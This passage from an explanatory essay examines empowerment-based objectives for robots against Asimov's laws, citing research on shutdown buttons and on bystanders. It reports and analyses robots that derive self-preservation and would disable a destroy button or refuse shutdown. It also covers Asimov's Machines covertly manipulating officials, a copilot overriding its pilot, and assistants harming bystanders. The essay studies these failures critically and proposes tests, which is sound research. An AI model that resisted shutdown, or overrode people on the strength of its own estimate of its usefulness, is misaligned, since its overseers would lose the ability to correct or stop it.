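This would also set the weights that a weighted sum leaves unspecified, because a robot's survival would count for as much as the human empowerment that depends on it. Salge and Polani settle the scratch case this way, by counting the injuries that the surviving robots could prevent.

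In the earlier example, the robot chooses between option A, which keeps it intact, and option B, which destroys it to give the human another hundredth of a bit. Suppose a door will jam in 50 steps and shut the human in a small room unless the robot is there to open it. If the horizon is shorter than 50 steps, the jam doesn't affect the score and the robot chooses B. With a long enough horizon, the score includes the places beyond the door, which the human can reach only if the robot survives, so the robot chooses A.

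To make that calculation, the robot needs a forward model that predicts the jam, its own ability to open the door and its later decision to do so. If the model predicts each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, and a single mistake spoils the forecast, its forecast for step 50 will be right only 61 per cent of the time. Uncertainty lowers computed empowerment, so a robot with such a model would tend to undervalue its own survival.

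Computation is also a problem, because five actions allow about $9 \times 10^{34}$ possible sequences of 50 steps. Salge and Polani mention a shortcut that keeps only the most meaningful sequences and builds longer ones from them, but they expect long-term effects to require methods that work at several timescales. Even with unlimited computing power, a long horizon can make every state score the same, as in the maze of a hundred cells. The usual open-loop calculation also misses much of the value of an obedient robot, because the simulated person can't notice that the door is stuck and then call for help.

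Salge and Polani present the conjecture as a hypothesis and do not test it in their simulations. A designer could test it in a small simulated world by removing the two lower terms, lengthening the horizon, and checking whether the robot begins to avoid damage and respond to signals.

### The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict"

In *I, Robot*, Asimov (1950) had already imagined robots that reason this way. In "The Evitable Conflict", the book's last story, computers called the Machines run the world economy. Small things have started to go wrong. World Steel is overproducing, and the Mexican Canal is two months behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, the world Co-ordinator, suspects that members of the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, are ignoring the Machines' instructions. He plans to outlaw the Society.

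The robot psychologist Susan Calvin says that nothing is wrong. The Machines work for all of humanity, so their First Law forbids harm to humanity, a rule that Asimov later called the Zeroth Law. Economic disruption would do the most harm, and destroying the Machines is the most likely way to cause it. Calvin concludes, "Their first care, therefore, is to preserve themselves, for us." According to her, they have been causing small setbacks that remove their opponents from important posts. One man loses his factory but finds another job.

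Calvin admits that she is guessing. But her argument has the same form as Salge and Polani's, and it moves self-preservation above obedience, because the Machines derive self-preservation from the First Law instead of the Third. If Byerley ordered them to shut down, the same argument would give them a reason to refuse.

The human empowerment term also gives the robot a reason to preserve itself. A robot that values its survival as a means to human empowerment gives survival the full weight of that term. If human empowerment ranks strictly first, an expected gain of a hundredth of a bit from the robot's future help is enough to override an instruction to shut down. Capping the robot's own term, as the previous section suggested, does not prevent this, because that term plays no part in the decision.

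Measuring human empowerment would reveal one loss that the Machines' First Law does not cover. Calvin explains that when an executive tends to disobey, the Machines learn by how much and adjust their next instructions so that his disobedience produces the result they wanted. The economy then ends up the same whatever he chooses, so the channel from his choice to the economy has zero capacity. A robot that maximised human empowerment would count this as a loss if the human's sensor registered the state of the economy. It could still accept the loss if it expected people to lose more otherwise.

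### An objective that counts only human power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) develops an objective with no term for the robot. Their revised theory, published in August 2026, builds the objective in four stages from "power", their goal-based alternative to empowerment.

The first stage scores one possible goal $g$ of one person in state $s$:

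$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the person has attained } g \text{ in } s \\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over what might happen, and $\gamma_h$ is a discount for delay. A goal the person is certain to reach in two steps scores 0.98 if $\gamma_h$ is 0.99. If time runs out first, the score is zero.

The second stage combines the person's possible goals into individual power, in bits:

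$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^2$$

Squaring the scores favours reliable outcomes. A choice between two certain outcomes gives a person 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses with four different results in total gives $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits.

The third stage combines everybody's power at one moment:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The people with the least power contribute most to the sum, and a larger $\xi$ protects them more. With $\xi = 1$, two people with 1 bit each have a combined score of zero. If the robot takes one person's only bit, the score falls below zero however much power the other person gains.

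The last stage covers the future:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\right]$$

Each future moment adds a penalty that grows steeply as people's power falls. The robot discounts later penalties by $\gamma_r$ and averages over the possible futures, and $\eta$ controls how strongly it avoids periods of low power. (The general formula has another parameter for uncertainty, which is set to 1 here.) The robot is more likely to choose actions that lead to a higher $L$, but it doesn't always choose the best one. Heitzig and Potham designed it this way because the measure may miss some important aspect of power, which a robot that fully maximised the measure might sacrifice.

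The robot matters in these formulas only because its behaviour affects how likely people are to attain their goals.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested an earlier version of the objective in a small grid world where a locked door separated a person from their goal. The robot did not know the goal and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This result supports the idea that a robot can learn a useful sequence of actions from human power alone, but the task involved no orders and no threat to the robot.

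Other methods for assisting people also leave out the robot's own empowerment. Heitzig and Potham report that Du and colleagues (2020) replaced human empowerment with an easier-to-compute measure based on how much the final states vary under random behaviour. Myers and colleagues (2024) approximated human empowerment with contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise which examples belong together. The language-model assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* aims only to increase the user's empowerment. The missing robot term hardly matters for an assistant that only suggests text, because its survival is rarely at stake.

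### Why the robot would follow orders

In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot can do either of two tasks, A or B, and a person wants one of them. If the robot does A without asking, the person can attain only one of the two goals and has 0 bits of power. If the robot offers two unlabelled buttons, the person has to guess, each goal has a one-in-two chance, and power falls to $\log_2(2 \times 0.25) = -1$ bit. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, a perfectly rational person has 1 bit.

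This fixes a weakness of transfer empowerment, which rates a robot that reverses every signal as highly as one that obeys. Here, the robot gains nothing from a consistent response unless the person can use it. The revised paper proves a more general version for one perfectly rational person. If the robot can make binding commitments, it does at least as well by committing to its best plan as by keeping its options open, because the person can plan around the commitment.

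Heitzig and Potham also find that the robot sometimes asks for confirmation before it obeys. In their model, the person gives the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$, and the robot acts only after receiving the same answer $k$ times in a row. If the answers differ, the process starts again. The person's score for either goal is

$$\frac{\gamma_h^k(1-\epsilon)^k}{1-\gamma_h^k\left(1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k\right)}$$

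With an error rate of 10 per cent and a discount of 0.99, the score is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. The best choice is therefore two rounds (an order and one confirmation). The 2025 paper recommended three rounds for the same figures, because its formula did not discount the delay in the final, successful attempt.

The result assumes the robot cares only about the person's power at that moment. According to the 2025 paper, a robot that also cared about the person's later power would ask more often, because the person keeps the choice for as long as the robot waits. It would still obey eventually, since a person whose orders never took effect could not attain either goal. So this part of the conjecture holds in simple models, although the robot obeys more slowly than Asimov's Second Law requires.

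### The pause button and the destroy button

The objective also gives the robot a reason to preserve itself, which can take precedence over the person's wishes. Heitzig and Potham consider one person and a robot that always takes the best action. The person has $y$ bits of power while the robot is working and only $x$ bits while it isn't. A pause button stops the robot until the person restarts it, and a destroy button stops it permanently. The robot can enable or disable either button.

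Each enabled button adds 1 bit to the person's power, because the person can choose whether to use it. The robot expects the person to keep it paused for a fraction $p$ of the time, and to destroy it with probability $q$ at each step when that is possible. For most values of $p$ and $q$, the robot enables the pause button and disables the destroy button.

The reasoning is a comparison of gains and losses. The pause button gives the person 1 bit, but costs them $y - x$ bits whenever they use it. Destruction costs them the robot's help for good. When $x$ and $y$ are large, the paper's approximation for enabling the pause button is

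$$p\,\gamma_r\,(y-x) < 1$$

With $y = 100$, $x = 90$ and $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the robot enables the pause button if it expects the person to keep it paused less than about one-eleventh of the time. By a similar approximation, when that fraction is one-twentieth, the robot also enables the destroy button only if the chance of destruction per step is below about one in 1,000.

There are two exceptions. The robot enables both buttons if it expects that the person will hardly ever use either. If it expects the person to pause it almost all the time, it disables both, unless its help is worth less than 1 bit.

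The figure of one-eleventh probably makes the robot look too tolerant. The paper defines 100 and 90 as bits, but its calculation treats them like numbers of attainable goals. In the formula for $L$, with $\xi$ and $\eta$ both equal to 1, losing 10 bits multiplies the penalty by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. The condition then becomes

$$p\,\gamma_r\,(2^{10}-1) < 1$$

so the robot accepts a pause button only if it expects to spend less than about a thousandth of its time paused. If its help were worth only 1 bit, it would always accept the button. The general pattern survives, but the more helpful the robot believes it is, the less control it will allow.

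A robot can resist destruction even when its help is worth almost nothing. By the paper's approximation, such a robot still disables the destroy button if the chance that the person will press it is more than about 1 per cent at each step. It does so because destroying the robot would also end the person's ability to pause it, which the objective counts as part of the person's power.

The most important assumption is that the robot helps, so that $y$ is greater than $x$. People want an off switch largely because a robot might do harm, but the model has no state in which it does. A fault that makes the robot overestimate its help also makes it more likely to disable the buttons when the person most needs them.

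Under Asimov's laws, a robot must obey an order to self-destruct unless obeying would let a human come to harm. Heitzig and Potham's robot, by contrast, can refuse such an order because the person would permanently have fewer options if it obeyed. They leave open whether refusing is undesirable, since the robot refuses only when doing so increases human power by their measure.

### Power and dependence as side effects

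An objective that leaves out the robot's own power also gives the robot no reason to limit that power. Heitzig and Potham warn that a robot might gain more power than the people it is helping. For example, if it does research and shares its findings, some of them may make sense only to the robot. They say it is debatable whether this is a problem as long as people also gain power. It becomes a problem if the robot later malfunctions, because the objective will not have limited how much damage the robot could do.

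Dependence is another risk. A robot that expects to be available indefinitely can raise human power by doing things for people, and may have little reason to teach them to manage without it. Someone who relies on the robot to open every door has as much power as someone with a key, but loses that power when the robot breaks down.

Heitzig and Potham propose making the robot plan as if it might break down, by adding a fixed breakdown rate to its world model. The rate must exceed $1-\gamma_r$, which is 1 per cent per step if $\gamma_r$ is 0.99, so that the robot expects to break down within the period it cares about. It then has a reason to leave people with keys and skills of their own. The designer puts the rate in a wrapper around the learned model, so the robot should not unlearn it after a long run without breakdowns.

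They also suggest adding a chance that the robot becomes corrupted and starts to minimise human power. This should give the robot a reason not to accumulate power that a corrupted version of it could use against people.

Both remain proposals, and the analysis of the two buttons includes neither. A breakdown rate would make the robot's survival less valuable, because the robot would have less future help to protect. But by the same kind of approximation as before, a rate just above 1 per cent would only roughly double the chance of destruction the robot tolerates, so a remedy for dependence may leave most of the resistance to shutdown in place.

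### A derived interest or an explicit one

Any robot that plans far enough ahead to see that people will need it can derive an interest in its own survival from the human term. Adding a low-ranked robot term doesn't remove that interest, so the designer is choosing whether to add an explicit one as well. That choice depends mainly on how far ahead the robot plans.

A robot that plans only a few steps ahead usually needs an explicit term for its own empowerment, because it can't foresee the help it would give later. The designer can inspect a low-ranked term, cap it or set it to zero. But the term protects the robot even when nobody needs the robot any more, and rewards it for gaining abilities that are no use to anyone.

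A robot with a long horizon and a good forward model already values its own empowerment as a means of helping people, so an explicit term for it mostly counts the same benefit twice. The term also gives the robot a reason to gain power that has nothing to do with people, so it makes sense to leave it out. The robot's derived interest in its own empowerment needs no separate weight, and it shrinks if a replacement robot is available. But it depends on the robot's own estimate of how useful it is, and the designer can't cap it without also limiting how much the robot cares about people.

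One way to limit the robot's own term is to make human power a constraint. Heitzig and Potham describe a version in which the robot may take an action only if long-term human power would not fall below the level it would have if people kept their present power indefinitely. The robot could then pursue another objective within that limit. Its own survival would take top priority only when losing the robot would push human power below the limit.

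In Asimov's laws, a shutdown order outranks the robot's survival. Neither a derived interest nor a low-ranked term guarantees this, so the designer needs a separate rule that ranks above human empowerment. Nayebi's assistant uses such a ranking, with deference and a working off switch above usefulness. The drawback is that the robot will stop when told to even if somebody is relying on it at that moment, which Asimov's First Law would forbid.

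Whichever version the designer chooses, they can measure how strong the derived interest has become by simulating a person with an off switch. They can lengthen the horizon step by step and record the horizon at which the robot first interferes with the switch, then repeat the test with a robot that wrongly believes it is helping.

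## Checking the objective against the failures in Asimov's stories

In most of Asimov's robot stories, a robot follows the Three Laws and does something its makers did not want. A designer can use these plots to test an objective that ranks human empowerment first, by asking what in the objective corresponds to the cause of each failure. A failure carries over if the objective also allows it. It disappears if the objective gives the robot a reason to behave differently, and it changes form if the cause remains but leads to other behaviour. A story can show that a set of rules allows a failure, but not how likely the failure is.

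### Who counts as human

In ". . . That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), a manufacturer wants to sell robots on Earth, where both sensible and irresponsible people would give them orders. It asks two robots, George Nine and George Ten, to work out whose orders should come first. They decide to rank people by education, principle and reason, and to ignore differences of body. The two robots rank above ordinary humans by that standard, so they conclude that their own orders should take priority.

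The word "human" in the laws corresponds to a detector in the robot's software, which determines whose actions and perceptions go into the top-ranked term. The formula for empowerment doesn't distinguish humans from anything else that can act and sense, such as a dog or another robot. If the detector classified the robot itself as human, the robot's own empowerment would count as human empowerment. In the earlier example, the robot arm had 23.3 bits of empowerment and the person beside it had 3.7, so a robot that added the two would sacrifice all of the person's empowerment to save the arm.

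The Georges concluded that they were human by reasoning about what "human" means. A robot with a fixed detector for humans can't do that, but a detector that keeps learning can drift to the same result. For example, if it has learned to recognise people by speech and purposeful movement, it may start to accept robots as they get better at both. The failure therefore applies to any robot that can revise its own detector.

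In *Robots and Empire* (1985), the people of the planet Solaria have left behind robots deliberately made to recognise someone as human only if they speak with a Solarian accent. They attack visitors from other planets without breaking the First Law. A human-first ranking has the same flaw, since nothing in it rules out a narrow definition of "human". A robot using such a definition would treat an unrecognised person as a moving obstacle that makes the user's surroundings less predictable, so the objective may even reward the robot for pushing that person aside.

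Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, list recognizing humans as the first of three difficulties in programming the First Law. The robot would have to check whether anything it meets is human, even a shape moving in the shadows beside a road. The test would also have to withstand deception, since armies already use decoys. They doubt that any algorithm can solve the problem.

A designer still has to decide what the robot should do when the detector is unsure. Suppose the detector gives a 40 per cent chance that a shape under a blanket is a person, and that a person there would have 3 bits of empowerment. If the robot counts only shapes that are more than 50 per cent likely to be people, it ignores this one. If it instead multiplies empowerment by the probability, the shape counts for 1.2 bits. But fifty shop mannequins, each with a 10 per cent chance of being a person,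 would then count for 15 bits in total and could outweigh a real customer.

If a robot is strong enough to hurt somebody, mistaking a mannequin for a person is usually less harmful than mistaking a person for an object. The designer can test the person detector on the people it is most likely to miss, such as small children, people lying down and people in wheelchairs or costumes, and record how the robot behaves around each of them.

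### What the robot knows

In *The Naked Sun* (1957), a murderer gets robots to poison a man by splitting the job into innocent steps. One robot adds a substance to water without knowing why, and another serves the water without knowing what is in it. The detective, Elijah Baley, realises that the First Law stops a robot only from knowingly doing harm.

A robot's knowledge corresponds to its forward model. When the robot that mixes the drink computes human empowerment, the glass is on a table and nobody has lost any options. The robot that serves the drink models the glass as containing water. Neither robot computes a loss of human empowerment, so even giving it strict priority does not protect the victim.

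Génova and colleagues' second difficulty is a similar trick that relies on delay. A killer robot could arrange for its victim to die a week later, and if only immediate effects matter, it has done nothing wrong. They ask whether the limit should be a week, a month or a year. In an empowerment calculation, the time horizon sets that limit. If a poison takes eleven steps to act and the robot looks ten steps ahead, the calculation shows no loss of empowerment for the person when the robot serves it. One step later the robot can foresee the loss, but by then the person has drunk the poison, and the robot can help only if there is an antidote.

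Génova and colleagues also cite a proof that no general procedure can determine whether a program will harm people. A robot with a finite model and a fixed horizon avoids this problem because its calculation always stops after a fixed number of steps, leaving out whatever happens later.

One advantage of an empowerment calculation over the law as Baley understands it is that the robot can act on a suspicion. Suppose the robot that mixes the drink sees a one-in-100 chance that somebody will swallow it and lose 3 bits of empowerment. The expected loss is 0.03 bits, and a robot that strictly ranks human empowerment above its own would refuse to mix the drink unless doing so also gave people at least that much. Unfortunately, the same robot might refuse to mix weedkiller for a gardener because somebody could swallow it.

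The same failure occurs whenever the model is wrong or covers too short a time. A designer can test for it by splitting a harmful task among several simulated robots, or into several orders given to one robot on different days, and seeing whether any robot refuses. A shared record of what each robot has done would help, because the robot serving the drink could then check what went into the glass.

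The murderer in the novel has a larger plan to build crewless warships whose robot brains assume that every other ship is crewless too. Those ships would need a detector that can tell when there are people on board another ship, and a better forecast of what a missile does would not help them.

### Acting and allowing

"Little Lost Robot" (1947) takes place at a research station where people work for short periods in gamma radiation. The exposure is safe for them but ruins a robot's brain, and robots keep destroying themselves in unnecessary rescues. The station therefore obtains robots whose First Law forbids them to harm a human but doesn't require them to prevent harm to one. Susan Calvin points out that such a robot could release a heavy weight above somebody, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then choose not to catch it.

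Having the robot maximise human empowerment closes this loophole. Salge and Polani suggest that this could keep a robot both from causing harm and from allowing it. The formula measures what the person will be able to do, regardless of who brought this about. Once the weight is falling, the robot will catch it because doing so leaves the person with more empowerment than letting it fall.

But the loophole can return if the designer replaces the maximised term with a floor. As an earlier section explained, the closest match to "may not injure" is a floor at the level the person would have if the robot did nothing. Suppose the robot recalculates that level at every step:

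1. The robot considers letting go of the weight. Its forecast includes catching the weight a moment later, so the person loses nothing and the robot may let go.
2. The weight is now falling. If the robot does nothing, the weight will hit the person, so the floor has dropped to the level of an injured person. The robot meets the floor by watching.

The designer can prevent this by calculating the level once, before the robot lets go, and keeping it. A fixed minimum for every person would also work, as long as being hit would take the person below it.

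How the objective handles the station's original problem depends on the robot's horizon. People in weak radiation can still do everything they could do before, so a robot with a short horizon computes no loss of human empowerment and stays outside. This saves the robot, but it would also ignore a worker who had forgotten to leave if the injury would appear only after the horizon. A robot that has a longer horizon and ranks human empowerment strictly above its own would go in for the slightest chance of somebody staying too long, which is the behaviour the station was trying to stop.

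### Hurt feelings

In "Liar!" (1941), the robot Herbie can read minds, so it knows what people hope to hear. It counts hurt feelings as harm and therefore lies, telling Calvin that a colleague loves her and telling a mathematician that he will be the next director. When Calvin shows Herbie that it will hurt somebody whether it answers a question or stays silent, its brain breaks down.

A robot that measures empowerment would not have Herbie's reason for lying, because disappointment usually leaves a person able to do the same things as before. It would also avoid Herbie's breakdown, because a robot that compares numbers always finds a highest one or a tie, and it can break a tie at random.

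The objective does not make the robot honest. Salge and Polani's calculation lets the simulated human try every sequence of actions, whatever the real human believes. If a robot falsely tells someone that a door is locked, the simulated human can still open it, so the lie does not reduce the person's calculated empowerment. Heitzig and Potham's measure could fall, since it depends on how people are likely to behave, but only if the robot's model of the person includes the false belief.

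The scratch example points to a more serious problem, which is that empowerment ignores pain and pleasure unless they affect control. A patient under general anaesthetic for an hour-long, painful operation can neither act nor perceive, so their empowerment is zero for that hour. Without the anaesthetic, they could still move and speak, so a robot that maximised human empowerment over that hour would withhold it. If human empowerment ranked strictly first, a lower-ranked term for comfort could not change the decision.

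Giving comfort the same rank as empowerment requires a way to weigh one against the other, which is the third difficulty Génova and colleagues raise. In their example, a robot looking after a child has to compare the pleasure of playing with the pleasure of a sweet, and then consider education and health as well. The usual solution is a weighted average with "arbitrary coefficients". Herbie fails in "Liar!" because he gives feelings too much weight, and a robot that measures only empowerment would fail by giving them none.

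### Whether people want options

Salge sees the focus on empowerment as protection against overbearing robots. In *Empowering robots for ethical behavior* (2017), he said that people want robots that maintain their empowerment, and do not want to be "oppressively protected by robots" that try to remove every chance of harm.

The claim is right about extreme cases, such as the robots that put people into safe containers. Whether a robot imposes lesser restrictions depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose a climber has 6 bits of empowerment on a mountain, with a 1 per cent chance per step of a fatal fall, but would have 5.5 bits at home with no such risk. A robot that looks one step ahead calculates an expected 0.99 × 6 = 5.94 bits on the mountain, so it lets the person climb. If it instead uses the person's expected empowerment 20 steps ahead, the chance of survival falls to 82 per cent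 and the expected value to 4.9 bits, so it keeps the person at home.

The robot's choice changes at a horizon of nine steps. Salge and Polani hoped that a longer horizon would produce obedience and self-preservation, but it can also produce the protectiveness that Salge wanted to avoid. Sometimes people want this protectiveness, as when a parent puts a gate across the stairs to keep a small child from falling. An adult climber would probably object to similar protection, but a robot that only adds up options has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

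Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), argues that empowering people is almost the only objective such a system needs. He reasons that people's long-term plans look much the same whatever their goals, because nearly every goal requires them to stay alive, learn and keep their options open. A helper that maximised their long-term empowerment would therefore act as if it knew their goals. Cannell makes an exception for short-term pleasures, such as an expensive meal eaten alone, which he would handle with values the system learns from people.

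The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that people want things other than options. Cannell had argued that people have curiosity, fun and the desire for status because these help them gain empowerment. Byrnes accepts that they may have evolved for this reason, but argues that people want to have fun and avoid suffering for their own sake. If so, an AI that pursued human empowerment would be aiming at something different from what people want for themselves.

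Byrnes also asked how the formula distinguishes an AI that gathers resources for someone from one that brainwashes them into seeking power, if both leave the person more powerful. Cannell answered that an AI more capable than people would do better to produce the wealth itself. Brainwashing would then be inefficient, but the formula still would not count it as a loss.

The disagreement matters most when somebody wants to use up an option. Suppose a person has £100 and could buy any one of ten things at that price or keep the money. They have 11 possible outcomes, or 3.46 bits of empowerment, which falls to zero once they buy something. A robot that maximised their empowerment at each step would always advise them to wait.

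Du and colleagues saw something similar when they built a copilot for people landing a simulated spacecraft. With a suitable weight on human empowerment, the copilot made the craft easier to control and helped people land. With too much weight, it tended to override the pilot and hover, since a craft has fewer places to go near the ground.

Cannell attributes this to a poorly chosen weight and a game that ends too soon. He argues that if fuel were limited and there were a mission to carry out after landing, landing safely would keep the most options open. That is plausible, but the copilot would then be landing because hovering wastes fuel. It would still resist a pilot who wanted to land somewhere with no way to take off again.

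Even Cannell's proposal needs a second human term, for the values that the system learns. If a designer ranks this term strictly below human empowerment, it will almost never affect a decision. It has to share the top rank, or the robot needs a separate rule that lets people give up options when they choose to. Byrnes's objection therefore counts against using empowerment as the only measure of what is good for humans, but not against ranking humans above robots.

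### One human against another

Neither a ranking of humans above robots nor the First Law covers an action that helps one human at another's expense. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) found this gap in the First Law when they built a simple version of it into a small wheeled robot for *Towards an Ethical Robot*. Other robots played humans heading for a hole in the floor. The first robot predicted the consequences of its possible moves and could save a "human" by blocking its path.

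The robot had no trouble saving one human. With two in danger at once, it saved one of them in 16 of 33 runs, both in three, and neither in the remaining 14. It had time to save at least one, but sometimes it started towards one human, noticed the other and turned back until it was too late for both. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because a rule that makes the robot keep to its first choice would stop the hesitation, though it would not tell the robot which person to choose.

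A robot that adds up the empowerment of everyone nearby could hesitate in the same way. If two people are equally easy to save, small errors in its estimates can change which rescue it ranks higher from one step to the next. A designer can detect this by placing the robot halfway between two simulated people in equal danger and counting how often it changes direction.

In ordinary life, the more common problem is probably a robot assigned to help only one person. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies such robots in Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each have a goal to reach, and both can succeed. The assistant does not know their goals. It learns by trial and error to maximise the user's empowerment, and its reward does not include the bystander's.

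In one of the first four example layouts, the assistant blocked a corridor with a box, whichever of four measures of the user's influence or choice was used. This helped the user and shut the bystander out.

For a revised version of the paper, Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. Assistants with a body could move only boxes next to them, while those without one could move any box. For comparison, they also trained assistants to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which this happened.

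| Assistant | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Has a body and pushes boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Has a body and pushes or pulls boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Has no body and moves any box | 31% | 58% |
| Has no body, moves any box and can freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

For the assistants with a body, the difference between the two objectives could be due to chance. Among those without a body, the assistants that maximised empowerment did much less damage. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help the user and so gets in the bystander's way less often. They also suggest that the figure of 96 per cent is so high because an assistant that has inferred a goal may treat the bystander's movements as interference and freeze the bystander. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander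 moves at random, so an assistant that maximises empowerment has less reason to freeze the bystander.

Some bystanders lost empowerment through neglect. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it would not have helped the user. An objective that maximises empowerment treats causing a loss and allowing one alike, but only for the people it includes. This assistant's objective left out the bystander, much as Asimov's Solarian robots did not count visitors without the right accent as human.

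The percentages measure disempowerment relative to a random assistant, which sometimes frees a trapped bystander by accident. Leaving the bystander alone thus counts as disempowerment, even though the bystander would have lost nothing compared with an assistant that never moved. The percentages therefore combine harm with failure to help. The program that generated the layouts also put boxes next to the user at the start, which gave the assistant something to move. The results show that disempowerment is common in small, crowded grids, but they are not an estimate of how common it would be in a home or a hospital.

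Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose. Suppose the assistant chooses actions that help the user at the bystander's expense more often than the random assistant does, by a total of $\eta$ over the run, with later actions discounted. If each such action costs the bystander at least $\delta$ and all other differences benefit the bystander by at most $\epsilon$, the bystander's total loss is at least

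$$\eta\delta - \epsilon$$

If $\eta$ is 5, $\delta$ is 0.2 bits and $\epsilon$ is 0.4 bits, the bystander loses at least 0.6 bits. The loss depends on how often the assistant takes such opportunities, so the bystander can lose much more with one assistant than with another in the same room.

Yang and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, in another 110 layouts where each person had to collect a key before reaching the goal. An assistant that considered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximising the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also led the user to reach the goal less often and the bystander more often.

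Whether this tradeoff is good depends on whom the assistant is supposed to serve. The researchers weighted both people equally and note that no correct answer exists to check the weights against. The assistant also has to know what each bystander can do, which is less realistic with more people in the room.

Ranking the user strictly above the bystander would not help, because the bystander would then matter only when two actions empowered the user equally. A floor might work better: the assistant could help the user as much as possible without leaving any bystander less empowered than if it had stayed switched off. This would not free the person in the corner, but it would keep the corridor open. Yang and colleagues did not test such a rule.

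### The Zeroth Law and the empowerment of many people

Asimov addressed conflicts between humans by adding the Zeroth Law, which concerns humanity as a whole. It forbids a robot to injure humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which draws on science fiction to improve robot behaviour, dates the law to 1985 and lists it above the original three. The First Law then has an exception where it conflicts with the Zeroth Law, so a robot may injure a person to protect humanity.

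In *Robots and Empire*, the robot Giskard is the first to act on this law. It lets a plot to make the Earth slowly radioactive go ahead, because it expects the radiation to drive people to settle the galaxy. Giskard cannot be certain that humanity will benefit, and the uncertainty destroys its brain. In the later novel *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Giskard's companion Daneel admits that the law has proved impossible to apply: "Injury to a person can be estimated and judged. Humanity is an abstraction."

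Empowerment lets a designer represent humanity with a single number, but the designer has to choose how to combine people's scores. If the robot adds them, a plan that gives a million people an extra 0.00001 bits each raises the total by 10 bits, which would justify taking all 3 bits from one person. Using a sum therefore in effect adds an unwritten Zeroth Law, because it lets the robot harm one person to benefit humanity.

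Because bits are logarithms, a sum gives some protection to people with few options. If someone goes from eight possible outcomes to one, they lose 3 bits, and another person with eight outcomes would need more than 64 to outweigh that loss. But gains to a large enough crowd can still outweigh it, as in the example of the million people.

The robot could instead maximise the empowerment of whoever has least. But if one person is in a coma that the robot can't treat, the lowest empowerment is zero whatever the robot does, so all its options tie on the human term. Under strict priority, the lower-ranked terms would then decide, and the robot could put its own empowerment ahead of everybody else's. Heitzig and Potham's formula avoids this because it gives the most weight to people with the least power but still counts everyone.

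A third method, which Cannell mentions as one possibility, treats humanity as a single agent, with everyone's actions as the sent signal and everyone's perceptions as the received one. Suppose two people each have a switch, and a lamp lights only if exactly one of them presses their switch. If each knows that the other will do nothing, each can control the lamp and has 1 bit of empowerment, so the sum is 2 bits. As a single agent, they have only 1 bit, because the lamp has two states.

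Now suppose that, as far as each person can tell, the other presses at random half the time. The lamp is then equally likely to be on or off whatever either person does, so each has zero empowerment. The pair treated as one agent still has 1 bit. If people had no way to coordinate, a robot that maximised the empowerment of humanity as a whole could therefore score highly in a world where no individual controlled anything.

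Uncertainty destroyed Giskard, but a robot that works with averages would fail differently. It would compute a smaller benefit for an uncertain plan and still carry the plan out if that benefit was the largest available. One safeguard is to give each person a floor that no total can outweigh, which restores the First Law's protection of individuals. The robot then needs another rule for emergencies in which every option leaves somebody below the floor.

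The verdicts on the stories are as follows, with a test for each.

| Story | Counterpart in the objective | Verdict | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ". . . That Thou Art Mindful of Him" | A human detector that the robot can revise | Carries over | Show the detector increasingly humanlike robots, including the robot itself |
| *Robots and Empire* (the accent) | A human detector that is too narrow | Carries over | Try the people it is most likely to miss |
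| *The Naked Sun* | A forward model that is wrong or too short | Carries over | Split a harmful task among robots, and delay the harm beyond the horizon |
| "Little Lost Robot" | The difference between causing and allowing a loss | Disappears with a maximised term, but can return with a floor | Let the robot drop something it could catch |
| "Liar!" | The difference between harm and loss of control | Changes form, from too much concern for feelings to none | Offer a small gain in options that causes severe pain |
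| *Robots and Empire* (the Zeroth Law) | The rule for combining many people's empowerment | Changes form | Offer a tiny gain to a crowd at the cost of one person's whole empowerment |

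## Objections to ranked laws, and which of them apply

Engineers and philosophers have criticised the Three Laws as a scheme for real machines since at least the early 1990s. Some object to the wording, some to the ranking, and some to putting the robot last. A designer who replaces the laws with empowerment terms avoids most of the objections to the wording, but still ranks those terms and usually still puts the robot last.

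### Rules written in words

Clarke (1993) argued in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* that a robot needs judgement to apply the laws, because the meaning of an order depends on its context. In one of Asimov's stories, somebody tells a robot to pull a control bar towards it "firmly". The robot is much stronger than a person, so it bends the bar and ruins an experiment. The words "harm" and "human" cause similar trouble in the stories already discussed.

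Empowerment avoids this problem because its formula contains no such words. It also gives a definite, though possibly wrong, answer to a question that Clarke thought the laws left open, which is how to compare a likely minor harm with an unlikely serious one. A 50 per cent chance of losing half a bit reduces a person's empowerment by 0.25 bits on average, and a 5 per cent chance of losing 3 bits reduces it by 0.15, so the robot accepts the second risk.

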